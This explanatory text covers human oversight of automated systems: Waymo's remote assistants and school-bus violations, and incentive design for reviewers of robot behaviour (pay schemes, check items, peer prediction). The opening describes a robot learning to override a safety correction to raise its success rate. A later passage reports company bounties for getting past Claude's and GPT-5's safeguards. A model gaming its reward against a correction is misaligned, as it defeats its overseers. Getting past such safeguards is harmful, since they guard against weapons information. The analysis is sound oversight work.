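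Rewarding the robot for seating the mug is enough only if either slot will do. Suppose the second supervisor chooses the right slot because a child often sits on the left. If the left slot is slightly easier to reach, a robot rewarded only for seating mugs will learn to use it and override the safety correction. To prevent this, the organisation would have to ask the supervisor for the reason and turn it into a rule that the robot may not break to raise its success rate.

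## Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi with nobody inside can still get help from a person at a distance, but that person usually can't steer it. In *remote driving*, the person steers, brakes and accelerates over a video link. In *remote assistance*, also called remote guidance, the person gives the driving software information or advice, and the software continues to drive.

Delay matters much more when a person drives the car remotely than when they only answer its questions. A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and their commands take time to reach the car. If these delays total half a second, a car at 35 mph moves nearly eight metres before it responds. A person who only answers a question can take several seconds, provided the car can wait safely and the right answer doesn't change in the meantime.

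In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey (2026), Tesla says its remote operators can advise a car, change its path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. Remote driving avoids the wait for somebody to come out and move the car, but operators can take control only when it has stopped or nearly stopped. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 its staff had used this only in training.

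### One request, step by step

Markey sent questions to seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles. Waymo's reply, by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, describes what happens when a car needs help:

1. The driving software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. The request goes to a free remote assistant who has passed a test for that kind of task. The tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle.
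3. The software keeps control of the car and keeps working on the problem. It resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.
4. If the request is still open, the assistant answers it, on average within seconds, and becomes free for a request from another car.
5. The software uses the answer or rejects it.

In one of Waymo's examples, a remote assistant suggests a route, and the car waits before taking it because a cyclist is about to cross. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, works similarly. Its operators can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see what the software plans to do next.

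The car's final check of a remote worker's answer catches some mistakes better than others. The car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, such as a cyclist. But when the software can't tell whether a bus's lights are flashing and sends the question to a remote worker, it has little evidence for overruling a wrong answer.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of the remote assistants worked in the Philippines. The Blaze reported that he couldn't tell Markey how many. McNamara's letter gave figures two weeks later. About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars that makes over 400,000 paid trips a week. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two Philippine cities.

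A senior team in the United States handles crashes and deals with the police. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries.

These figures don't show how often the cars need help. There are about 43 cars per assistant (3,000 divided by 70), but the assistants answer requests from the whole fleet and don't watch particular cars. If each answer took 30 seconds and nobody paused, 70 assistants could give 1.4 million answers a week, or 3.5 per trip. If they were busy only a tenth of the time, they would give about one answer for every three trips. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen, but it treats the number as a trade secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises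 all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often people help their vehicles.

An average workload also doesn't show surges. If a power cut knocked out the traffic lights and 500 cars asked for help at once, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds per car would reach the last one after about three and a half minutes. Waymo plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage. Zoox says it will take cars out of service if its operators become too busy.

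Waymo measures its assistants by how often they are correct and how long they take. Speed matters because a slow answer can leave a car blocking a road, but measuring it may discourage an assistant from taking a second look. Team leaders check a sample of requests and coach staff every month. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of the sites and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance. Neither Waymo's letter nor its account of the audit gives the share of answers that are wrong.

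### The objections to overseas staff

Markey called the use of overseas assistants "completely unacceptable" (Sims, *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*). He argued that their information could be out of date, that the connection could be open to attack and that they might not have US driving licences. He also objected to sending the jobs abroad (Futurism). Representative Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

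Waymo replied that the assistants never drive the cars and that network routes matter more than distance. The typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its US sites and 250 from the Philippines. Markey's office points out that the second figure is two-thirds higher, but the difference is a tenth of a second in a process that takes seconds. A five-second wait for an answer causes a much bigger problem with outdated information, wherever the assistant is.

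The licence objection is harder to dismiss. Assistants in the Philippines need a Philippine licence, a clean driving record and good English. Waymo trains them on the road rules where its cars drive and retrains them every six months. It doesn't require them to have passed a US driving test, and Markey's office found no other company with a similar policy. Not having passed a US test can matter when the answer depends on local rules, such as whether a car may pass a stopped bus on the other side of the road, but not when an assistant is checking whether a passenger has left a bag on the seat.

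### Why the cars drove past school buses

Waymo's school-bus violations began with a software error, and the first known case was discovered without a remote assistant. In the Atlanta case of 22 September 2025, the driverless car approached the school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop sign on the other side.

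Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault. The driving software has a feature that keeps cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software could now classify the car as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

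Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta case, and says it found the event through its own monitoring. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company decided on a repair on 30 October and finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying still for a school bus. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

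The cars kept driving during those eight weeks. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, five came after Waymo had assured the district that an update would solve the problem. Some of these five may have happened before every car had the update.

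The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether the company would do so. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo what part remote assistants played around stopped school buses and what criteria they used to let a car proceed. It also requested video of any assistance given during a violation.

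### A wrong answer in Austin

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, both stop signs were out, and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way correctly stopped for the bus. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that the agency may revise, describes an incident that did not involve a crash. A Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human driver in another vehicle passed the bus, and then the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out, and the car behind followed.

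The NTSB has not published what the assistant could see or how long they looked. Passing cars may have briefly blocked the view, a still image may have caught the lights between flashes, or the assistant may have been careless despite a clear picture. The fix depends on the cause. An assistant who can't see the bus may need a better camera angle, but one who is rushing may need more training instead.

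The wording of the question could also have contributed. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "no" could answer either part. Separate questions would show which part the assistant thought was false. A "cannot tell" option would also help, as long as choosing it kept the car waiting.

The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. A wrong "yes" makes a car wait a little longer, while a wrong "no" could send it towards a child. Suppose passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. If p is the chance that the signals are active, the car should proceed only when

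p × 1,000 < (1 − p) × 1,

which means that p must be below about 0.1%. If the software considers active signals as likely as not, and assistants are wrong 1% of the time, one "no" leaves a 1% chance that the signals are active. That is ten times too high. A second, independent "no" would reduce it to about 0.01%, which is low enough. But two people looking at the same blocked view aren't independent, so the second assistant might need a later picture or another camera.

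This case weakens the companies' assurance that their vehicles will ignore dangerous advice, as Markey's office argues. It isn't evidence against using overseas staff, because the assistant was in Michigan. One case can't show how often assistants are wrong. Markey had asked every company for incidents in which remote assistance contributed to a crash, near miss or similar event. In a reply dated five weeks after the Austin case, Waymo withheld the answer as confidential. The NTSB published its account of the case on 3 March.

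Waymo says an assistant who makes a mistake loses their certification immediately and must retrain before handling live requests again. This may stop that person from repeating the error, but if the question or the picture caused the error, the next assistant could repeat it.

### Whether the repair worked

The Austin case also shows that a software repair can fix one kind of failure and leave the danger in place. Waymo had installed the new software by January 2026, and the car stopped and requested help before it moved. The recall report describes failures in which the software determined that the car was in the way. In Austin, a person gave the wrong answer to the car's request, and the repair doesn't prevent that kind of failure.

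More violations followed, including one on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency says most of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025, but it keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. It has not concluded that the repair failed.

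"Most" could describe either an improvement or a deterioration, because the period after the repair is so much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete. In the following year, schools were open for roughly nine months. Suppose NHTSA counted 100 incidents:

| Incidents before the repair | Incidents after | Monthly rate before | Monthly rate after |
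|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 22.5 | 6.1 |
| 18 | 82 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 90 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The monthly rate falls by nearly three-quarters in the first row, even though most of the incidents came after the repair, and doubles in the last row. The doubling might not mean that each car got worse, because Waymo's weekly mileage grew from about two million miles in October 2025 to more than four million by February 2026. The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

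Waymo says that it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but citations, like complaints, miss violations that nobody records. The company also says that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do. Peña contrasted the Austin cases with more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers there. The comparison has some basis, since five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. But because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, the two totals don't show whether a human driver or a Waymo car is more likely to pass a given bus.

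Blad reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August software release, the fault described in the recall report can't have caused it.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

Temporary traffic instructions can be less standardised than the lights and signs on school buses. In November 2026, California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents in which such instructions replaced the usual rules. In one, a Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling road block, in which police cars weave slowly across every lane to hold back traffic. Hogan describes the case in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country on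 18 November. Two days later, it recalled its cars because of how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs the traffic.

Remote assistance works poorly in situations that change within seconds. A car at 65 mph covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it would have to slow down before an answer could help. At a junction, an officer may wave the car forward and then hold up a hand before the assistant's "go" arrives. A car that confidently misreads the situation may also not ask for help.

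A US licence wouldn't guarantee the necessary local knowledge either. Hogan, an American motoring journalist, didn't know what a rolling road block was until he moved to California. He slowed down and stayed behind the police because it seemed sensible. A remote assistant might do the same if the request showed the whole scene, but if asked only "is the left lane clear?", they could correctly answer "yes" even though acting on that answer would be dangerous.

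Each remote assistance session gets one car past one obstacle. To prevent the next failure, engineers have to work out what the cases have in common, change the software or the question remote assistants are asked, and test the change on situations that differ from those that caused trouble. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says it reviews recordings of its remote assistance sessions to find improvements to its product and policies. It also designs its trucks to pull over safely if nobody answers, but this does not protect against a wrong answer.

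Waymo's recalls over closed lanes show how difficult a general repair can be. Earlier in 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. It restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA. In November, closed lanes were again part of a recall, and Waymo took its cars off freeways altogether. It had refused to do the equivalent around Austin's schools. Keeping cars away from a situation means fewer rides for the company, but it protects people from faults that nobody has found yet and doesn't depend on a remote assistant giving the right answer.

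## Pay, credits and other incentives for reviewers

Like remote assistants, other reviewers can have a reason to hurry. Organisations want accurate reports, especially of rare failures, but reviewers often gain more by getting through items quickly or giving the answers their employer wants to hear.

Economists call this a *principal–agent problem*. The organisation (the principal) relies on the reviewer (the agent) and can see the reviewer's answers but not the effort behind them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version for people who compare chatbot answers. The reviewer judges some share of the items carefully and picks at random for the rest. Careful work is tiring, so reviewers choose the share that best balances pay against effort. The organisation can influence that choice only through what it checks and what it pays for. Honest reviewers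 can also produce bad labels if they are exhausted or lack the right expertise.

If 5% of a robot's attempts are bad, a reviewer who calls every attempt "fine" without watching the videos is right 95% of the time, more often than a careful reviewer who judges 90% of them correctly.

### What each form of pay encourages

A reviewer who watches 40-second videos of the mug-racking arm in full can review 90 an hour and, at 20 cents a video, earns $18. (The pay figures for this arm are invented.) A reviewer who watches only the first ten seconds of each earns $72 an hour and misses every mug that falls off the rack at the end. A flat wage of $18 an hour removes the reason to hurry, but reviewers earn the same whether or not they watch the videos.

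| Basis of pay | What earns more money | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Each video | Speed | Skipping through videos, or calling them all "fine" |
| Each hour | Time logged in | Slow or inattentive work |
| Accuracy on check items | Right answers where the organisation already knows the answer | Enough care to pass the check and no more |
| Severity of failures found | Reports of serious failures | Exaggeration, and neglect of minor faults |

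Paying reviewers for each serious failure they find seems closest to what the organisation wants, but it's difficult when failures are rare. If one attempt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer has to watch about 11 hours of video, on average, to see one. The organisation would have to pay about $200 per failure found to match the $18 hourly wage. Even a reviewer who never missed a failure would have a 37% chance of finding none in 1,000 videos and earning nothing for 11 hours of work, so most people would want a basic wage as well.

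A prize of $200 also makes it worth reporting anything that might count. The organisation can discourage this by charging for false alarms. If a confirmed danger earns R and a false alarm costs L, a reviewer who thinks a video is dangerous with probability p gains by reporting it when

p × R > (1 − p) × L,

or when p is above L/(R + L). With a prize of $200 and a charge of $2, reviewers should report anything they consider at least 1% likely to be dangerous. A charge of $50 would raise that threshold to 20%, and they would keep quiet about many cases that deserve a second look. So a small charge is better than a large one when missing a danger costs much more than checking a false alarm.

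### Bonuses for passing a check

Many organisations combine a basic wage with a bonus. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a bonus that depends on check items, which are cases with known answers that an organisation mixes into the ordinary work. Reviewers who do well enough on these items get the bonus, and the rest get only the wage.

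With more check items, a programme can measure a reviewer's effort more accurately, but the reviewer can also aim closer to the pass mark. Suppose a reviewer gets every check item right on videos they watch carefully and half of them right on the rest, and needs 80% to earn a bonus. If they watch 70% of the videos carefully, they will get about 85% of the check items right. This gives them an 82% chance of the bonus with 10 check items and a 93% chance with 100. Watching 90% of the videos carefully would add 17 percentage points to their chance with 10 items but only about 7 with 100. A reviewer who knows how the test works therefore has less reason to make the extra effort when there are more check items.

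The organisation can raise the pass mark, though more good reviewers will then lose the bonus through bad luck. It can also pay in proportion to the share of check items answered correctly, so that any extra care earns something. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both schemes with an ideal in which the organisation can see effort directly. As the number of check items n grows, the shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n with proportional pay, and more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), with a pass-or-fail bonus. At these rates, going from 25 check items to 100 would cut the shortfall to a quarter with proportional pay and to about two-fifths with a bonus. The rates describe what happens when there are many check items, so they don't show which scheme is better with only a few.

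Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend check items that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. They tested 90 people on Prolific with two kinds of check item: ordinary comparisons for which an AI model predicted a clear winner, and items containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option". People who failed an ordinary-looking check also did worse on the rest of the work, and this gap was larger than the gap for the instruction checks. The result helps an organisation decide whom to pay, but it doesn't show that a bonus made anyone more careful.

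Edge cases often have no clear answer, so an organisation that follows this advice will leave many of them out of its checks. A reviewer could then earn every bonus by spotting dropped mugs, without ever thinking about a grip that might have cracked a handle. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether a reviewer's answers are consistent with each other, which doesn't require a known answer. This catches reviewers who answer at random, but it misses those who call every video "fine", because their answers are consistent.

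### Bounties for harmful behaviour

AI companies also offer prizes to outsiders who can make a model behave harmfully. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past safeguards meant to stop Claude answering questions about chemical weapons. It offered $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight of its questions, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single method. It paid the winners $55,000 in total. Later that year, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single method that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to be approved and sign a confidentiality agreement.

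Fixed questions make these prizes easy to judge, because judges only have to check whether the entrant got the answers. A robot company would find it harder to write clear rules, since people can disagree about whether a near miss was dangerous. It would also have to stop entrants from creating real danger to win. The prizes pay for a determined search, which is useful when ordinary use would almost never reveal the fault. But the number of winners doesn't show how often a fault will occur in normal use. Rewarding only the first success also gives entrants little reason to report partial successes, which might help their rivals.

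### Candy, hard tasks and a leaderboard

People can be persuaded to help with rewards other than money. For *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a two-armed robot near a university café for two weeks and let anyone with a university card use it. The robot's arms stood behind plexiglass and copied the movements of a second pair of arms that the visitor held. A tutorial on a tablet took less than a minute. The researchers offered two tasks each day, most of which involved getting candy out of a bin, a bag or a dispenser, and visitors could keep the candy they delivered to a hatch. 231 people used the robot in 817 recorded sessions.

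To find out what attracted people, the researchers on the first day let visitors to the robot pick up either a Hi-Chew or a Tootsie Roll from almost identical bins. Visitors spent twice as long on the Hi-Chew task, and in a separate survey of 16 people, 81% preferred the Hi-Chew.

Difficulty had a stronger effect. In another set-up, visitors could get a Hi-Chew either by taking it from a bin or by opening a sealed bag, taking one out and closing the bag again. They spent 4.18 times as long on the bag. In a third set-up, they spent 1.5 times as long getting jelly beans from a dispenser as picking up a Hershey's Kiss, although the survey had found a slight preference for the Kiss. Opening a bag takes longer than reaching into a bin, so these ratios overstate how much more often people chose the harder tasks. They are still good evidence that people will do difficult work for no extra reward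 if it is interesting.

The tablet also had a leaderboard. Visitors who looked at it gave more demonstrations, and the researchers rated those demonstrations higher on average. The researchers did not randomly assign visitors to see the leaderboard, so this correlation may only reflect that keen visitors were more likely both to practise and to check their scores. An easy success earned 10 points and a difficult one 20, but visitors marked their own attempts as successes or failures, so they could claim points they had not earned.

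Visitors spent only 54% of their time on the set tasks and another 36% playing, for example by trying to make the robot unwrap the candy. The researchers then trained policies with and without the crowd's demonstrations. The first four rows of the table show how often a policy succeeded in 40 attempts. The last two show average progress, because no policy completed those tasks.

| Task | Expert data only | Expert and crowd data mixed | Mixed data, then expert data alone |
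|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Chew from a bin, first day | 37.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Tootsie Roll from a bin | 42.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Hershey's Kiss from a bin | 20% | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hi-Chew from a bin, later days | 20% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Jelly beans from a dispenser | 48.9% | 8.9% | 19.7% |
| Hi-Chew from a sealed bag | 5.4% | 17.1% | 22.1% |

Adding the crowd's data to the expert data made four of the six policies worse. Training on the mixture first and finishing with expert data gave better results than expert data alone on four tasks, but it more than halved progress on the jelly beans. Visitors used the dispenser in many ways, which may explain why their data hurt. Some policies also copied bad habits from the crowd, such as grabbing several candies at once. Others learned to try again after a failed grasp, which the experts' demonstrations never showed.

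The café visitors demonstrated what a robot should do rather than judging what it had done. They got the candy only if the robot delivered it, so the reward was evidence that the task had worked. A reviewer's click on "fine" provides no such evidence, and giving candy for every click would reward reviewers whether or not their judgments were right. The points for self-reported successes are closer to a reward for reviewing, and they have the same weakness.

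The appeal of difficult tasks probably carries over to reviewing. Reviewers who can choose their own cases may pick strange and difficult ones, which helps to find edge cases, but they may then neglect random audits, where most videos are dull. It is sensible to assign and pay for the dull work and let reviewers choose the rest.

### Credits for running comparisons

RoboArena, the network that ranks robot policies by pairwise comparison, rewards its reviewers with credits. In the system Atreya and colleagues describe, a reviewer earns one credit for each comparison they run and can use it to have their own policy compared with another in the pool. This takes about as much effort as testing the policy locally, but the results come from many more places. Several institutions also sponsor free comparisons for researchers who don't have a robot.

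Reviewers earn credits for the number of comparisons they make, regardless of how careful they are. A careless vote on a ten-second task earns the same as twenty minutes on a difficult scene. Reviewers can also save time by setting easy tasks, which are less informative.

Reviewers who submit policies also have a stake in the ranking. With seven policies and random pairing, two in seven of a reviewer's comparisons would include their own policy. Reviewers aren't told which policies they are running, but after months of work on a policy they may recognise how it moves. If one reviewer ran 100 of the 612 comparisons and voted for their own policy every time it appeared, that policy's share of wins could rise from 50% to about 58%. The server could prevent this by never sending reviewers their own policies, though they might still recognise a close rival's.

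A programme could also make credits depend on the quality of the votes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a test for unpaid chatbot users who compare answers. The system occasionally shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives less weight to users who often prefer the worse one. RoboArena could run the same test with an old policy that everybody agrees is poor, but this would use robot time on comparisons that provide no new information about the policies.

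### Paying reviewers for agreement

Often nobody knows the right answer, so a programme can only compare a reviewer's answer with another reviewer's. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that use this comparison to reward careful, honest answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. A year earlier, Drazen Prelec had proposed the related *Bayesian truth serum*, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will answer.

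The simplest rule pays two reviewers whenever they agree. Take a batch of mug videos in which 5% of the attempts are bad, and two reviewers who each judge 90% of the attempts correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If reviewers earn 1 point when they agree, those who work honestly earn an average of 0.82 points per video. But if both reviewers call every video "fine", they always agree and earn 1 point per video without watching any of them.

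Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, correct for this by subtracting the agreement that would be expected between the two reviewers' answers to unrelated items. Each honest reviewer calls 14% of the videos bad, made up of 4.5% that really are bad and 9.5% that are fine. If one reviewer judges one video and the other judges a different one, their answers match with probability

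0.14 × 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.76.

Honest reviewers therefore earn 0.82 − 0.76, or about 0.06. Two reviewers who always say "fine" agree whether they watch the same video or unrelated ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. A reviewer who always says "fine" also earns 0 when paired with an honest one.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honest effort is the best response to another reviewer's honest effort, and that no other stable combination of strategies pays reviewers more. Their proof covers questions with two possible answers. It assumes that each reviewer judges several items, that reviewers who make an effort do better than chance, and that those who don't can only guess. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to questions with more than two answers. Under its rule, honest reporting pays at least as much as any other stable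 combination of strategies, and more than answering without looking at the items.

The reward for honesty becomes tiny when failures are rare. If b is the share of bad attempts and a is the reviewers' accuracy, honest work earns an average of

2 × b × (1 − b) × (2a − 1)².

With 90% accuracy, this is 0.32 when half the attempts are bad, 0.06 when 5% are, and 0.0013 when one in 1,000 is. At the lowest rate, chance affects scores far more than whether the reviewer is honest or lazy. Even if the programme knew the expected agreement exactly, an honest reviewer would have to judge about 160 videos at the 5% rate before their average score was two standard errors above zero. At one in 1,000, they would need about 360,000 videos, or 4,000 hours of work. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to a queue of suspicious cases. In the earlier example of a detector in many kitchens, about 4% of the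 flagged attempts were dangerous, which would give honest work an average score of nearly 0.05.

Reviewers can also coordinate on something easy to see. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, use the example of students who grade each other's essays. They could look only at the length or formatting and still agree. In the mug videos, suppose that 14% of the mugs are red and both reviewers call every red mug's attempt bad:

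| What both reviewers do | Agreement on the same video | Agreement on unrelated videos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch and answer honestly | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Always say "fine" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Call every red mug's attempt bad | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Reviewers would earn four times as much by following the useless rule about red mugs as by working honestly, and they can apply the rule from a still image. They would have to settle on the rule first, which is hard for strangers who never communicate but easy for colleagues or members of the same online forum. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no payment scheme of this general kind, based only on reviewers' reports, can guarantee that honest work pays best if reviewers also have a cue like the red mugs.

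In their alternative, a trusted person judges a random sample of items. Reviewers earn money for agreeing with that person on those items and a flat amount for the rest. Honest effort can then be the best choice whatever the other reviewers do. They also show that this needs fewer trusted judgments than combining spot checks with any suitable form of peer prediction they knew of. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule avoids random checks, which they considered very wasteful at the scale required, but only by assuming that careless reviewers have nothing to coordinate on.

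Spot checks also need adjusting for rare failures. In the mug videos, a reviewer who always says "fine" would agree with a perfect trusted judge 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the honest reviewer. If half of the checked videos showed failures instead, the lazy reviewer would be right on 50% of them and the honest one on 90%. If watching a video properly takes effort that the reviewer values at 10 cents, and one video in 20 is a check, the bonus for each correct check must be at least $5 to make watching worthwhile (0.05 × 0.4 × $5 = 10 cents, where 0.4 is the difference between 90% and 50%). But the organisation needs a collection of known failures before it can make half the checks failures.

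Later researchers have tried to fix weaknesses in peer prediction. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) calls the problem of easy cues a very strong criticism, because such cues are common in practice. It describes a rule by Kong and Schoenebeck that pays careful reviewers for predicting what careless ones will say. The rule assumes that careful reviewers can see everything the careless ones see. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for simple rules under which honesty improves a reviewer's chance of reaching any given score. Most earlier rules make honesty best only for the average score, so a reviewer whose bonus depends on reaching a certain score may prefer to gamble.

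### Reviewers who want to steer the result

Some reviewers care less about the pay than about what the machine will do afterwards. Suppose five people each say how fast a home robot should move, and the company uses the average. Four of them say 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 metres per second, and the fifth wants 0.4. An honest answer from the fifth gives an average of 0.56, but an answer of 0 lowers it to 0.48, much closer to what they want.

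Training on comparisons can be open to the same tactic. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work which found that standard methods combine preferences in much the same way as the *Borda count*, a voting system that gives each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking. A voter can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if they think the rival is second best. A reviewer who prefers cautious robots could likewise rank a good but faster robot below one that drops things.

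The company could use the median speed instead. The middle answer is 0.5 whether the fifth person says 0.4 or 0, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median also doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle, which may matter if the fifth person has a small child. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in training, where methods that discourage strategic answers can produce a worse final policy. The survey also points out that reviewers may be ideologically motivated. A better payment rule can't correct for who gets hired, and the survey notes that a platform's hiring process affects whose preferences it collects.

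### Pay, conditions and privacy

Recent reporting gives more detail about the people who record movements for robots to learn from than about those who judge the robots' actions. The Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* describes workers who film themselves doing chores, one of them for $80 per two hours of footage. A couple in Pasadena, who earned $1,200 each, weren't paid for one cooking video because steam blocked the view, and they have avoided steamy dishes since. Refusing to pay for an unclear video may be reasonable, but here it discouraged the couple from recording conditions that any kitchen robot will have to deal with.

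The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) reports a similar loss at Encord, a San Francisco company that sells robot training data. One operator can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee, which he says can cause some discomfort. When he spills, he deletes the recording because the company generally doesn't want mistakes. That may delete examples of how to recover from a spill. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for data. It plans to have people take over remotely when robots fail, and to move that work to cheaper places once it knows what the robots get wrong.

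Reviewing can be just as relentless. In *The eyes of Amazon* (2022), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism describes an AI camera system that monitors workers shelving products in an American warehouse. When the system fails, reviewers in India and elsewhere receive a video, and their answers help improve Amazon's software. One reviewer in Bengaluru called the work "very hectic". More of this work now concerns robots. The Denver Gazette reports that Objectways, a company in the Indian town of Karur, has begun to label videos of robot arms folding boxes and humanoid robots sorting laundry.

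These recordings also affect people who never agreed to help train a robot. A worker in the Amazon warehouse said it was demeaning to have somebody watching him every second. At a garment factory outside Delhi, managers told tailors that the cameras on their heads would show clients the quality of their work and lead to pay rises. The tailors suspected the recordings were really for AI. According to The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), they took out the memory cards and found three-minute clips of their hands, their work and everything they had said. A home robot that sends recordings of its failures to reviewers could also record a family's children and visitors, who have no contract with the company.

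## Quality control and the meaning of disagreement

Suppose three reviewers watch the robot arm put a mug on the rack, and two pass the attempt while the third fails it. The third reviewer may have skipped half the video. Or all three may have watched carefully, but the mug came to rest on the rack's edge and the instructions don't say whether that counts. Or the mug may be standing upright, and the third reviewer thinks clean mugs belong upside down. Closer checks on reviewers help only if the reviewer skipped part of the video. The mug on the edge calls for a clearer rule or a better camera angle, and checking won't settle a disagreement about which way up a mug should stand.

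A programme can often tell these causes apart by checking who disagrees and on which videos. If one reviewer differs from the others on many ordinary videos, carelessness is likely. If careful reviewers keep splitting over the same few videos, the rule is probably unclear or the recording poor. Differences in values tend to split reviewers into the same camps repeatedly, even after the programme has clarified the rule and supplied a better view.

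### Catching careless reviewers

Check items can test either attention or skill. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which asked people to label online posts about well-being, included three attention checks in every 30 posts. Each check told participants which label to choose, and the researchers excluded the answers of anyone who failed two of the three. A person clicking at random would avoid exclusion half the time if there were two labels, and about one time in ten if there were five. Passing shows that someone read the instruction, but it doesn't show that they can recognise distress.

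A skill check for the mug arm would use attempts whose results an engineer had confirmed at the rack. A small test will screen out the worst reviewers but let some mediocre ones through. If each reviewer gets 10 known failures and must notice at least eight, someone who normally notices 90% of failures will pass 93% of the time, but someone who notices only 60% will still pass 17% of the time.

Throwing out bad work is also expensive, because the organisation has usually paid for it. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. The researchers discarded the answers of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Answers from local students cost $68.75 per 100.

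A programme can also test a reviewer's consistency by showing them the same video twice, some days apart, but this will not reveal errors they make every time, such as misreading the camera angle.

### What a majority vote can correct

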